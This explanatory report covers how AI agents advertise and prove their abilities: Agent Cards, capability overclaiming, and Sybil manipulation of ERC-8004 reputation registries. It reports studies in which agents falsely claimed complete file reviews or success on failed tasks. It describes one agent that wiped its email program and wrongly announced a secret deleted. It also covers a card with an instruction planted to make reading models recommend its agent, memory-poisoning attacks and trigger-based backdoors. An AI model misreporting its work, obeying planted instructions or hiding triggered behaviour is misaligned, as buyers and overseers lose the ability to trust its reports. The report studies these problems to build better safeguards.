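The Model Context Protocol (MCP), from the AI company Anthropic, connects agents to tools. An MCP server offers tools, such as one that extracts the text of a PDF, each with a name, a description and a format for its inputs and outputs. An agent that calls a tool gets the output back and continues doing the job, whereas under A2A it hands the job to someone else's agent. The tool's description is self-reported, like a skill on an Agent Card.

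Few organisations publish cards so far. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, probed 36.1 million domains and found 310 valid cards. Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, checked 22,341 hosts from a catalogue of programming interfaces and found cards from 65 providers. Neither search could detect cards that companies share privately, so the protocol may be more widely used than these counts suggest. Some of the cards Lane found led to MCP servers, apparently because providers wanted a standard way to list their software's capabilities and had little preference about which protocol it came from. A draft standard, specification.website's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)*, would let a domain list its MCP servers and A2A agents in one file.

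### What is on the card

The current specification gives a card 14 fields, eight of them mandatory.

| Field | Mandatory | Content | How a client could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| name, description | yes | free text | no direct check |
| skills | yes | for each skill, an ID, a name, a description and keywords | test the agent |
| version | yes | a version number that the operator chooses | no direct check |
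| supportedInterfaces | yes | addresses and protocol versions | connect to them |
| capabilities | yes | technical features, such as sending partial results | use them |
| defaultInputModes, defaultOutputModes | yes | types of file the agent accepts and returns | send a file |
| provider | no | the organisation's name and website | identity credentials |
| securitySchemes, securityRequirements | no | how to log in | log in |
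| documentationUrl, iconUrl | no | links | open them |
| signatures | no | signatures on the rest of the card | verify them with the public key |

Everything above the last row is self-reported. Claims about how to reach the agent are easy to check, since a false one soon causes a failed connection. A false claim about a skill is harder to notice because the agent can still return an answer that looks normal. The specification describes skills as "largely a descriptive concept" covering what the agent is likely to succeed at, but it doesn't call for a success rate or evidence. There is also no standard field for the underlying model or past jobs, though operators can add their own fields through extensions.

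A signature covers the whole card except the signatures field, so a provider cannot sign only the skills. The provider puts the card into a standard form, so that every computer produces exactly the same text, and signs that text. The client rebuilds the text from the card it received and checks the signature against it.

The client also has to know whose key it is. The signature can include an address from which to fetch the public key, but an impostor can also sign a card and publish a key. A client avoids this problem if it already has a trusted list of providers' keys. A valid signature then proves only that the provider issued this exact card. This protection is optional, and in AG2, a toolkit for building agents, developers must switch on signing and checking separately, according to AG2's *Card Signing* page.

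Guirao Aguilera and colleagues had two annotators read all 310 cards, and the annotators agreed on 96.8% of them. The final labels were 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card advertised "94.7% accuracy" and contained an instruction for models reading it to recommend the agent first. The annotators judged only the text, so a card that lists "summarise contract clauses" for an agent that can't do it would count as benign.

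The protocol treats reports of finished work similarly. The agent doing the job sets the task's status, and "completed" means the task has finished successfully. There is no status to show that the client has checked the result. A completed task accepts no more messages, so a manufacturer that discovered the nine unread contracts would have to open a new task to complain.

A2A also lets agents work together without revealing their memory or tools to each other. That suits companies with trade secrets, but it means the contract agent does not have to share the log showing that it opened only thirty-one files.

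### A market for lemons

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) starts with a case much like the manufacturer's. A planning agent hires another agent to summarise the indemnification clauses in a contract. The hired agent runs on a cheap model that writes fluent legal prose but mixes up who indemnifies whom. Its summary looks fine, so the planning agent uses it.

Mittal's explanation is that buyers see an agent's claim but not how reliable the agent is. Suppose half of the contract agents are right 92% of the time and the other half 55% of the time, and all of them list the same skill. A buyer can expect only the average, 73.5%, and will pay accordingly. A careful provider that spends money on a better model and thorough testing earns no more than a careless one, so it does better to stop spending. As more providers stop, the average falls towards 55% and the price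 falls with it. Careful providers with better opportunities elsewhere may leave the market.

An agent does better by advertising honestly when the cost of pretending to be a good agent exceeds the gain from passing as one, which Mittal writes as *c > g*. The cost *c* includes getting through buyers' tests and losing business after bad work.

For example, suppose a provider earns $370 more a month if buyers think its agent is right 92% of the time instead of 55%. If keeping up that impression for a poor agent costs $500 a month, the provider loses $130 by overclaiming and does better by being honest. If it costs only $200, the provider gains $170 by overclaiming, and buyers still can't rely on what providers claim. The tests must also be cheap for good agents. A provider will put a good agent through them for $50, but not for $400, which is more than the extra $370 it would earn.

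A real market would probably collapse less completely than the unprotected market in Mittal's model, where buyers learn nothing from the work they receive. A real manufacturer that got a good summary last month can go back to the same agent, which gives the agent's operator some reason to maintain quality. The argument is strongest for first-time purchases and for work whose faults take a long time to appear.

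The model also doesn't quite match the problem it is meant to explain. In the proofs, each provider knows how good its agent is and chooses what to claim, but Mittal describes the typical overclaim as sincere, made by an agent that is wrong about itself. A penalty does little directly about honest mistakes. A high *c* could more plausibly help by giving the operator a reason to test the agent before writing the card.

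### Errors along a chain

Agents can pass parts of a job on to other agents, and their errors add up. In Mittal's example, one agent extracts the obligations from a contract, a second summarises the clauses and a third resolves the cross-references. If each is right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is

```
0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.614
```

or about 61%, although every agent in the chain reports success.

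If the three agents always failed on the same contracts, the whole chain would be right 85% of the time, more often than if they failed independently. One mistake is enough to spoil the final answer, so errors do less harm when they fall on the same contracts. Shared errors are more harmful in BOINC, where they can make a wrong answer win the vote.

Checking each step helps a good deal. If the checks catch half of the errors and somebody corrects them, each step is right 92.5% of the time and the chain about 79%. But the checker must be able to recognise an error, which is often hard.

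### Descriptors, test tasks and memory

Mittal proposes a "Trust Layer" on top of A2A and MCP, with three parts. The first is a fuller description of each skill. Instead of just "summarises indemnification clauses", a card might give a reliability of about 0.91, the test that produced this figure, the test's size and date, and the model version. It could add that accuracy falls on documents longer than about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and that the figure expires after 30 days. The number alone would be an unsupported claim, but the evidence could make it credible if others can repeat the test.

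The second part is test tasks. Before sending the real contracts, the buyer sends one whose answer it already knows, as volunteer computing projects can do with ringers. Mittal estimates that this adds at most one extra call for each new combination of provider and task, which looks too low because an agent that is right only 55% of the time would pass a single test 55% of the time. If the buyer sets ten tests and requires eight correct answers, that agent passes about 10% of the time and an agent that is right 92% of the time passes about 96% of the time, but the buyer has to pay for ten calls. Buyers could share this cost by relying on an independent tester's signed results.

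The third part is a record of outcomes. Each confirmed result changes the agent's reputation, which spreads from agent to agent roughly as in EigenTrust. Old evidence expires, and a new model version triggers fresh tests. If the operator swaps the model without declaring it, buyers have to infer the change from worse results.

Mittal's paper is an analysis and includes no measurements from a working market. Its one simulation contains no language models, and Mittal chose the reliability figures. In the simulation, quality collapsed within a few rounds when buyers took claims at face value, and recovered when *c* rose above *g*. This result illustrates the proofs but can't show how large *c* or *g* is for real contract agents.

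### What models know about their own ability

The easiest way to fill in a reliability figure would be to ask the agent. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict whether they would succeed at a task, and to update their predictions during longer tasks. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would pass from tasks they would fail.

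So the estimates contain some information, even though they are too high. If an agent estimates a 90% chance of success on jobs it completes 60% of the time, and 70% on jobs it completes 30% of the time, a buyer with enough records can learn to correct for this, much as TRAVOS does with a witness, but a buyer new to the agent can't.

Newer and larger models were not generally better at telling the two kinds of task apart, although Anthropic's Claude models did improve. On long tasks, several leading models grew more overconfident as they worked. Showing models their past failures made some more realistic and improved their decisions, but had no such effect on others. These were 2025 models, so the size of the errors may well have changed since.

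*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) also reports overconfidence in all the models it covers, and finds that estimates made after the work were less accurate than those made before it. Seeing a proposed solution may make a model more inclined to believe it is correct.

Sometimes an agent's estimate of its chance of success contains no information. In an experiment in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), a small model with no special training gave its chance of success as exactly 0.50 before each of 64 simulated household tasks. It completed about 20% of tasks in the main tests. Its confidence during the tasks distinguished successes from failures fairly well, but counting the steps taken so far can do that too, because failed attempts tend to run longer.

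### Reports of work that was not done

The file-review experiment by Smyth and colleagues gives a more recent picture of what agents report afterwards. All the files fitted within each model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, and the instructions asked agents to explain how they had scoped the review. The twelve models differed less in whether they misled the user than in how they did it. These are the results for four of them, with 100 runs each:

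| Model | Opened every file | Admitted a gap | Did not mention the gap | Falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

Grok-4.6 rarely made a false claim, but it left the user uninformed in more than half of its runs. A buyer that searched only for false statements would rate it the most honest of the four models. If both false claims and silence count as misleading, 59% to 96% of incomplete reviews were misleading, depending on the model.

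Smyth and colleagues also required six of the models to share the work with subagents, which the main agent starts and supervises. The agents opened more files, but a large majority of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic acknowledging that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. If the manufacturer's contract agent worked this way, the closing line about forty contracts might just repeat a subagent's claim.

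In a separate part of the false-success study, Advani used AppWorld, a set of simulated tasks with email, shopping and payment apps. The agents recorded "success" or "fail" in a database, so nobody had to interpret their wording. They recorded "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that had a recorded status. The models were old ones, such as GPT-4o, and current ones may do better. Advani excluded two agent designs from that figure because they recorded "success" whenever they finished, whatever had happened, which made the status useless. A2A's "completed" would be just as useless, even with newer models, if an agent's software set it automatically at the end of every job.

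### A secret that was still in the mailbox

Case studies can show how an agent's report about itself misleads people outside a test. For *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave agents their own email accounts, file storage and access to the chat service Discord. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail.

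One researcher, Natalie, emailed a made-up password to an agent named Ash and asked it to keep the secret. When Ash revealed that a secret existed, she asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so with her approval it wiped the email program on its own machine. It then announced that the account had been reset and the secret was gone. Ash's owner, Chris, looked in the mailbox on the email provider's website and found the message still there, because Ash had destroyed only its own access to it.

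The next day, Ash described the episode in a post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The researchers later heard that another agent had put Ash on a list of "arrests" for accessing and deleting confidential information. The deletion had never happened. If that agent relied on Ash's post, as seems likely, it had added a false self-report to its own record of Ash's conduct.

Shapira and colleagues set out to find weaknesses and did not estimate how often agents fail. Their agents also had fewer restrictions than the software's makers recommend. Still, the case shows why a buyer should look for evidence in a place the agent doesn't control, because the evidence on Ash's own machine would have matched its account.

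### Error and deception

Ash probably wasn't lying. It had wiped its local copy and may have had no way to see the one on the provider's server. Another agent in the study, Jarvis, listed six emails when a researcher asked for all those from a twelve-hour period, then produced 18 when asked to check. That looks more like carelessness than concealment, because an agent trying to hide the other twelve probably wouldn't have produced them when asked.

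Barkan and colleagues found that models' decisions were roughly rational given the models' own inflated estimates of success. The models acted as if those estimates were accurate, whereas a model deliberately overstating its ability should have turned down risky tasks. This favours error as the explanation for their overstated claims about ability, at least for those models.

False reports of completion are harder to explain. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) examined agents that control a body in a simulated world. Many reported success without having made any progress, while false reports from agents that had nearly finished were rare or absent. So these agents were not treating nearly finished tasks as finished. They may have misjudged the situation or used the report as a standard way to stop, but their behaviour alone can't show which.

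Training may produce a third kind of false report. Smyth and colleagues cite research suggesting that models can become more sensitive to what a grader seems to reward, sometimes at the expense of honesty. A model trained this way could learn that reporting work as complete scores well, without planning to deceive a particular user. In that case, changing what the training rewards may help more than warning the model to be honest.

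The card is different because a person or company usually decides what goes on it. An operator that lists a skill after seeing its agent fail at it is lying in the ordinary sense, and a penalty can deter it. If the operator never tested the agent, the claim is careless, and requiring test results would help more than a penalty.

### Comparing the card with the conduct

Software can screen cards before an agent acts on them, but like the human annotators, it can't tell from the text whether a plausible skill is real. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues had nine language models judge the 310 cards. GPT-5.5 flagged 25 of the 28 that people had marked as suspicious or malicious, along with 14 of the 282 benign ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged all 28 but also 129 benign cards, so blocking every card it flagged would exclude nearly half of the benign ones.

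Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes a tool, AgentTrust, that tests the agent itself. It reads the card and writes three kinds of request. For an agent that looks up current weather, these might be:

- a request within the skill, such as the weather in Paris
- an unrelated request, such as scheduling a meeting
- a near miss, such as how much snow Boston had last winter

A language model scores each reply from 0 to 1. If the operator allows access to the agent's internal records, AgentTrust also checks which tools the agent used, which can expose things that the reply hides. If an agent politely refuses an unrelated request after using a tool that doesn't match any skill on its card, its whole trust score falls to zero. If it answers a question about today's weather in Tokyo from general knowledge of the climate, without looking it up, that reply scores zero.

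Red Hat found that violations cluster around the near misses, but it published examples instead of failure rates. It acknowledges that the judging model may have the same blind spots as the agent it tests, that the tests cover only single exchanges, and that agents with dozens of tools are harder to assess. A2A doesn't require operators to give access to the internal records, and anyone without that access has only the judge's score to go on.

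AgentTrust also treats the card as a boundary, so doing something unlisted counts against the agent. The A2A specification only describes skills as things the agent is likely to do well, so an agent that answers the question about Boston's snow may have broken no promise. It matters more to the manufacturer that an agent can stay within a skill without being good at it. The contract agent could summarise a test clause, decline to book a meeting and get a high score, then skip nine files on a longer job. The records of tool use are the most promising part of the method, because on the real job they would show that the agent opened thirty-one files instead of forty.

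*TessIndex* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) proposes a permanent identity for each agent, tool or service, with proof of what it can do. A verification process would test the claimed abilities and security, and a blockchain would store a receipt for the result. Ordinary servers would hold the longer descriptions and the reputation data. Anyone could detect changes to the descriptions by comparing them with short fingerprints on the blockchain.

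TessIndex is a design, and others have yet to judge the tests its value depends on. The blockchain can show that nobody has altered a receipt since its creation, but not whether the test was difficult. Passing a test on three short contracts would be weak evidence that an agent can handle forty long ones. The proposal also lets creators issue and trade assets linked to their agents. This could raise Mittal's *g*, because a flattering receipt might increase the asset's price as well as bring in work. The tests would then have to be correspondingly harder to cheat.

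## ERC-8004 and the dispute over whether AI agents can hold a reputation

TessIndex is only a design, but AI agents already have a public reputation system. ERC-8004 went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. It is the standard for registries like the one where the manufacturer's purchasing agent found the contract agent. These registries keep their records on blockchains, public ledgers that many computers maintain jointly, so no single company can alter or delete the records. Singh (2026), in *What is ERC-8004?*, counts more than twenty blockchains with the official registries.

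### Three registries

The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a token, a digital item that has one owner at a time. The token points to a registration file that describes the agent and lists its addresses, which may include its Agent Card's address. The owner can edit the file or sell the token. The agent's ratings stay with the token when it is sold, so Singh advises buyers to check whether an agent has changed hands, since a previous owner may have earned its ratings.

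The Reputation Registry holds clients' ratings of agents. A rating is a number with up to two tags, such as "uptime", to show what it measures. It can also include a link to a longer review. Anyone can rate an agent except its owner and the accounts the owner has authorised to manage it. A client can withdraw a rating, but it stays on the ledger, marked as withdrawn. Anyone can attach a reply to a rating, for instance to show that the client received a refund.

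The Validation Registry lets an agent request an independent check of its finished work. The agent names a validator and points it to the work, and the validator posts a score from 0 to 100. The validator might rerun the job, verify a cryptographic proof or rely on a trusted execution environment. Its score would be an attested claim about the work. However, Singh noted in September 2026 that the developers had withdrawn the registry for rework, so it was not part of the official deployment. *ERC-8126*, a proposed Ethereum standard for verifying agents, would let verifiers post their results to the registry.

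ERC-8004 leaves the hardest jobs to others: defining a good score, ranking reviewers, handling payments and punishing careless validators. An earlier Ethereum draft describes the standard's contribution as making ratings public in a common format for other services to interpret.

In the first draft of ERC-8004, from August 2025, an agent that accepted a job also authorised the client to rate it. A later draft kept this rule and limited scores to between 0 and 100. A contributor to Ethereum's discussion forum urged the developers to drop the authorisation, arguing that it didn't stop fake clients and only discouraged feedback. The version now in use has neither rule. The contributor was right that authorisation didn't prevent false praise, since operators could authorise their own fake clients, but it did stop strangers from posting bad ratings of an agent they had never hired.

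### What the registries contained

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every registration and rating on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 agents and about 155,000 ratings.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
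| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings without evidence of any interaction | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registrations were placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% of the agents had no registration file. Most agents on BSC had a valid file, but two templates supplied 85.2% of the usable descriptions there, and few files listed a service. Even the 3%, 4% and 15% figures may be too high, because a listed service may not work. But bulk registration can have innocent causes. For example, an account linked to Nookplot, a platform on Base, received 6,975 new identities and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses.

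Reviewers can also support a rating with a payment receipt or a reference to a specific A2A task, but hardly any did. Xiong and colleagues therefore checked whether reviewers on Base had ever sent the kind of digital-dollar payment that agents commonly use, and 93.8% had not. Some may have used a free service or paid from another account, so their ratings could still be honest. But nobody reading the registry can tell these ratings from those of people who never used the agent.

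Singh recommends relying on ratings that come with a payment receipt, but the registry doesn't check the receipts. On Base, 92.6% of the ratings with a claimed receipt came from suspected fake reviewers, the same share as among ratings without one. Checking the receipts independently is also difficult. Of 669 ratings that gave a payment's unique number, 668 led to a single escrow account, which holds money for many agents. The payment was real, but on its own it didn't show which agent had earned it. An operator can also pay its own agent from a second account and get most of the money back.

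Ratings with the same tag may use different scales. On Ethereum, the tag "review" covered scores out of 5 and scores out of 100, so a 4 could be excellent or terrible. Some reviewers on Base used the number to record an agent's revenue in dollars, which can't be meaningfully averaged with a satisfaction score.

### How one rating can move an average

The registry has a function that averages an agent's ratings. Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with a mean of *m*, so that they add up to *nm*. One more rating, *x*, changes the mean to (*nm* + *x*) / (*n* + 1). To move the mean to a target *T*, an attacker solves for *x*:

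```
x = (n + 1) × T − n × m
```

If the contract agent has 20 ratings with a mean of 90, a competitor can pull the mean down to 50 with a single rating of −750 (21 × 50 − 20 × 90). The registry accepts any rating between −10³⁸ and 10³⁸. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its mean to zero. An attacker needs a more negative rating to offset a longer honest record, but submitting it doesn't cost more.

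A limit of 0 to 100 would stop this trick. An attacker who wanted to raise the mean would then have to post several perfect scores:

```
number needed = n × (T − m) / (100 − T), rounded up
```

The contract agent would need 20 perfect scores to rise from 80 to 90 if it already had 20 ratings, but few agents have that many ratings. The average rated agent had 2.0 on Ethereum, 6.8 on BSC and 4.3 on Base. Among ratings that seemed to use a 100-point scale, the median agent needed only one perfect score to reach 90, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer. The typical attack therefore costs as much as one rating, between a quarter of a cent and six cents.

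Xiong and colleagues compare this cost with what an attacker might gain. Among agents on Base to which the researchers could trace payments, the median agent had received $0.70 in total, or 259 times the cost of a rating. The comparison favours the attacker, but the sums are small. The study shows that manipulation is cheap and suspicious ratings are common, but not that anyone lost money by believing them. Cheating could become more sophisticated once a good score can win a large contract.

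### Tracing reviewers by their funding

A new account needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay fees, so somebody has to send it some. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer back to its first funder, then to that funder's first funder, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose trails led to a shared source as likely parts of a Sybil attack. They also linked accounts across the three blockchains when the same source had funded them.

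| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged reviewers | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median change in score for affected agents that kept some ratings | down 11.0 | up 9.1 | up 0.2 |

Shared funding makes the flagged reviewers suspect but doesn't prove they are fake. Two strangers who buy currency from the same exchange may both receive it from the exchange's account, and a company that pays its customers' fees would also link them. Xiong and colleagues excluded funding that came from smart contracts (programs on the blockchain), but they don't mention exchange accounts.

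The behaviour of the largest groups of reviewers is hard to explain as coincidence. On the BSC blockchain, 20 reviewers with the same funder posted 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of the total, including 6,295 in a single day. On Ethereum, nine reviewers with the same funder posted 90 ratings of three agents, and 89% of them were scores of 100.

The method can also miss coordination. On Base, somebody used a smart contract to fund 80 accounts. Each gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the accounts never did anything again. The rule about smart contracts excluded this funding link from the count, even though the accounts look very much like the work of one person. An attacker who knew the method could evade it by funding each account from a different source.

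Ratings from several accounts under one person's control are not independent opinions, whatever the motive, but coordinated ratings are not always attempts to deceive. A monitoring service that automatically rates agents from several accounts would produce a similar pattern. The big group on BSC mostly gave a score of 70, and removing the flagged ratings there tended to raise agents' scores, which would be odd if operators had paid for praise. Paid praise is a more plausible explanation on Ethereum. Flagged reviewers there had rated 81% of the rated agents that listed a service, and where other ratings remained, removing the flagged ones lowered the median score by 15.9 points.

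Xiong and colleagues also tested the ratings without relying on funding. If scores measured quality, an agent that operates on two blockchains should do about equally well on both. They found 159 agents with ratings on both BSC and Base, and the two sets of scores had almost no relationship (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Some of this may be due to different tags, and the agents' links across blockchains are self-reported. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal to join up such identities, would combine their records, but combining scores that don't agree won't make them more accurate.

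### Repairs to the registry

ERC-8004's averaging function requires the caller to list the reviewers whose ratings should count, and the standard warns that an unfiltered average is open to Sybil attacks. A manufacturer that listed twelve companies it trusted could ignore every fake reviewer. Such a list works for the same reason as EigenTrust's pre-trusted peers, but it doesn't help a buyer that doesn't know any reviewers. Xiong and colleagues found that the expected services for rating reviewers had not yet appeared. One company, Helixa, calculates its own scores for agents on Base, but these help only buyers who use Helixa.

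Xiong and colleagues recommend six changes:

- Hide identities that have no working registration file.
- Give every tag a fixed unit and range.
- Use a median or another average that resists extreme values, and limit each reviewer's influence. (One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times.)
- Require proof of a payment or a task, or at least count the ratings with proof separately.
- Make influence expensive, for example with a deposit that a reviewer loses after a successful dispute.
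- Group reviewers by funder or verified identity, limit each group's influence, and stop an owner's group from rating the owner's agent.

The researchers have not tested these changes. A median stops a single absurd rating from distorting the score, but an attacker can outvote 20 honest ratings with 21 false ones for less than six cents in fees on Base. Grouping reviewers by funder would catch careless attackers, but it could also suppress ratings from honest customers of the same exchange. Raising the cost of influence looks more promising because, like AgentValve's spending limit, it still works when nobody can tell who controls an account.

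Xiong and colleagues sent their findings to the Ethereum team behind the standard. ERC-8004 was still a draft in September 2026, so these rules may change. In a review the following month, Sun and colleagues gave its reputation system only partial marks because evidence of completed work remained optional.

### The case against agent reputation

All these repairs assume that an honest, well-kept record of an agent would be worth consulting. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, argue that such a record would not be worth consulting for agents built on language models. They describe reputation as a loop in which people observe and record someone's conduct, others use the record to decide whom to trust, and the prospect of losing that trust encourages good conduct. The loop has eight preconditions, which people roughly satisfy because each person has one body that lasts,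 remembers, suffers and cannot be copied.

| Precondition | Why reputation needs it | What undermines it in AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting identity | old ratings must describe the agent now for hire | swappable parts, free copying |
| Costly identity | a bad record must be hard to abandon | swappable parts, free copying |
| Continuity of behaviour | the past must help to predict the future | swappable parts, shifting personas |
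| Repeated dealings | the same agent must face the consequences later | swappable parts, shifting personas |
| Observable behaviour | others must be able to see or learn what it did | swappable parts, shifting personas |
| Memory | the agent and the community must both remember | detachable memory, free copying |
| Sanctions that hurt | losing a good name must be costly to the agent | detachable memory, free copying |
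| Learning from others' punishment | one agent's fate must deter the rest | detachable memory, free copying |

An AI agent consists of a language model, instructions, tools, stored memory and the software that connects them. The operator can replace any of these without changing the agent's name. ERC-8004 ties an agent's identity to a blockchain account, so its ratings stay in place when the model changes. A developer raised this problem on Ethereum's forum, pointing out that neither A2A nor ERC-8004 includes the model in an agent's signature.

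A model's manner and behaviour depend on the role its instructions give it, so an agent can change even when none of its components are replaced. Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which assigning a persona made a model's output up to six times as toxic. They also cite work that found that models drifted from their trained character during ordinary conversations, especially those about therapy or philosophy.

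A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed while it works, so it learns nothing lasting from a bad rating. Hu and colleagues imagine a "virtual jail" in which an operator tells an agent that it is being punished. The agent may write a convincing apology, but the lesson is lost when the operator clears the text. Stored notes can preserve the lesson, but operators can edit them and attackers can plant false ones. In one attack that Hu and colleagues cite, outsiders inserted false memories with a 98.2% success rate by sending the agent only ordinary queries.

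An operator can whitewash a bad record within seconds by copying the agent to a new identity. Somebody can also imitate a trusted agent by training a copy on its answers, then alter the copy and profit from its resemblance to the original.

Copying also lets agents build a record quickly. An agent could complete thousands of easy jobs in an afternoon, whereas a dishonest eBay seller needed months to collect enough praise for a large fraud. Hu and colleagues conclude that a reputation score would do harm, because it would give buyers false confidence and distract regulators from the operator. They compare it to a credit score for someone with dissociative identity disorder, which courts have struggled with for over a century because one body may contain several discontinuous selves.

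### How much the argument proves

The strongest objection is that an agent's parts can be swapped, and it applies to the registries now in use. Even Singh, who defends the standard, writes that feedback from last month describes the agent as it was then.

The objections about memory and punishment are weaker, because reputation not only gives people a reason to behave well but also helps others predict what they will do. An agent that cannot feel a penalty has no reason of its own to fear a bad rating, but its record can still help others predict its behavior. BOINC's records of volunteers' machines were useful in this way. Prediction works as long as the same configuration keeps running on similar work and somebody checks the results.

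A language model can give different answers to the same request, but this does not matter much for ratings. A contributor to Ethereum's forum argued that it makes them pointless, since a buyer will never get exactly the result that earned the score. But if an agent succeeds at nine jobs in ten, a buyer can still use its record to judge what to expect, unless the success rate has changed without anyone noticing.

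Deliberate changes in an agent's behaviour are a harder problem. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers trained models to behave well until a trigger appeared, and later safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. A thousand small jobs done well would be weak evidence of how such an agent would handle a large one. Human fraudsters also behave well until the stakes are high enough, but an agent can do this through thousands of copies at once.

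Hu and colleagues sometimes claim more than their sources support. In Friedman and Resnick's model, most cooperation survives when participants can change names at will, though newcomers are put at a disadvantage, but Hu and colleagues write that the model proved cooperation collapses. They also overextend Cheng and Friedman's impossibility theorem, which doesn't cover systems with pre-trusted peers.

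### Four replies

Four changes to the way agents earn a reputation might answer the objection. Each satisfies some of the preconditions:

| Precondition | Rate the operator | Void the record after a change | Require a deposit | Issue signed records for specific skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting identity | yes | until the next change | no | no |
| Costly identity | partly | no | yes | no |
| Continuity of behaviour | partly | mostly | no | partly |
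| Repeated dealings | yes | until the next change | not needed | no |
| Observable behaviour | no | no | no | partly |
| Memory | yes | no | not needed | only the community's |
| Sanctions that hurt | yes | no | yes | no |
| Learning from others' punishment | yes | no | yes | no |

One option is to rate the company that operates an agent instead of the agent itself. A company lasts, remembers and loses money when customers leave. Hu and colleagues accept that companies can have reputations, because shareholders, managers and employees suffer when a company behaves badly, and this also applies to companies that operate agents. But a company's overall record may be a poor guide to a particular agent. If nine of its agents are right 95% of the time and the tenth is right 55% of the time, the average is 91%, which would badly mislead anyone hiring the tenth.

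Hu and colleagues object that responsibility weakens as agents hire other agents, and that some agents may end up with no owner at all. Their objection limits this reply but doesn't defeat it, because a manufacturer can refuse to hire an agent unless a named company takes responsibility for it. The registry makes this difficult because the account that holds an identity may not belong to the operator. Xiong and colleagues found that one contract, belonging to the platform Olas, held 605 identities for separate services.

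The registry could void an agent's record when its configuration changes. It would attach ratings to a fingerprint of the agent's model, instructions, tools and memory, so any change would produce a new fingerprint with no ratings. Hu and colleagues recommend this as part of their alternative to reputation, and in doing so they nearly concede that a fixed configuration can have a useful record.

The buyer would need proof that the fingerprint matches what is running, which a trusted execution environment could provide. Sun and colleagues describe a system that uses one to link a model's test results to the answers it later gives customers. A contributor to Ethereum's forum wants the Validation Registry to record such measurements of code and running programs. But many operators rent their model from another company and can't prove what runs on that company's computers.

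It is also unclear what should count as a change. If memory is part of the fingerprint, every job creates a new agent and no record ever builds up. Leaving memory out would let an operator or an attacker change the agent's behaviour unnoticed. Frequent updates also keep records short. Under the beta model, an agent that completes ten jobs between updates can never score above 0.92. Operators would also have a reason to postpone a security fix that would erase a good record.

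A buyer could discount the old record after a change instead of discarding it. Suppose the contract agent had 40 good jobs and 2 bad ones before an update, which gives a score of 41/44, or 0.93. If the buyer counts each old job as a tenth of a job, the score falls to 5/6.2, or 0.81. The right discount depends on how different the new version is, and the buyer could estimate that difference by giving both versions the same test contracts.

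A contributor to Ethereum's forum proposed that agents deposit money in proportion to the value of the jobs they accept, so that ten thousand fake agents would need ten thousand deposits. AgentBond, which its developers presented on the same forum, has a version of this deposit system on a test network. An agent locks up money before accepting work, and the client receives it if two of three reviewers find that the agent failed.

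A deposit can work even if the agent feels nothing, because its operator loses the money. But the deposit has to be large enough. If an operator saves $100 by doing a job badly and clients notice one time in four, it must stand to lose more than $400. No deposit is large enough if clients never open the log. Hu and colleagues accept that large deposits could make fake identities unprofitable, but call this economic regulation rather than reputation. A buyer may not care about the difference. The more practical limitation is that a deposit shows an operator's wealth and confidence, not its agent's ability.

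Another weakness of the forum proposal is that it would turn a good record into tradable tokens that reduce an agent's future deposits. A dishonest operator could buy these tokens to avoid the larger deposit.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (February 2026), Tomašev and colleagues start with a permanent ledger of each agent's completed jobs, including the time taken, the resources used and the client's judgement of the result. They warn that an agent could improve this record by accepting only easy work, so they suggest replacing a single score with a portfolio of signed credentials, each for a particular skill. A buyer could look for an agent with a credential for translating legal documents, issued by an organisation the buyer trusts.

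A record of similar work should predict performance better than an overall average. The signature also shows buyers who vouches for the record, which they cannot tell from most ERC-8004 ratings. But an agent can still hide its bad credentials, as it can with FIRE's certified references, and an old credential is little help in judging a new model unless the issuer adds the configuration's fingerprint and an expiry date.

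Tomašev and colleagues also propose scoring how an agent works, including how clear and sound its reasoning is. But they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what happens inside it, so a persuasive agent could score well for an explanation that had little to do with its work.

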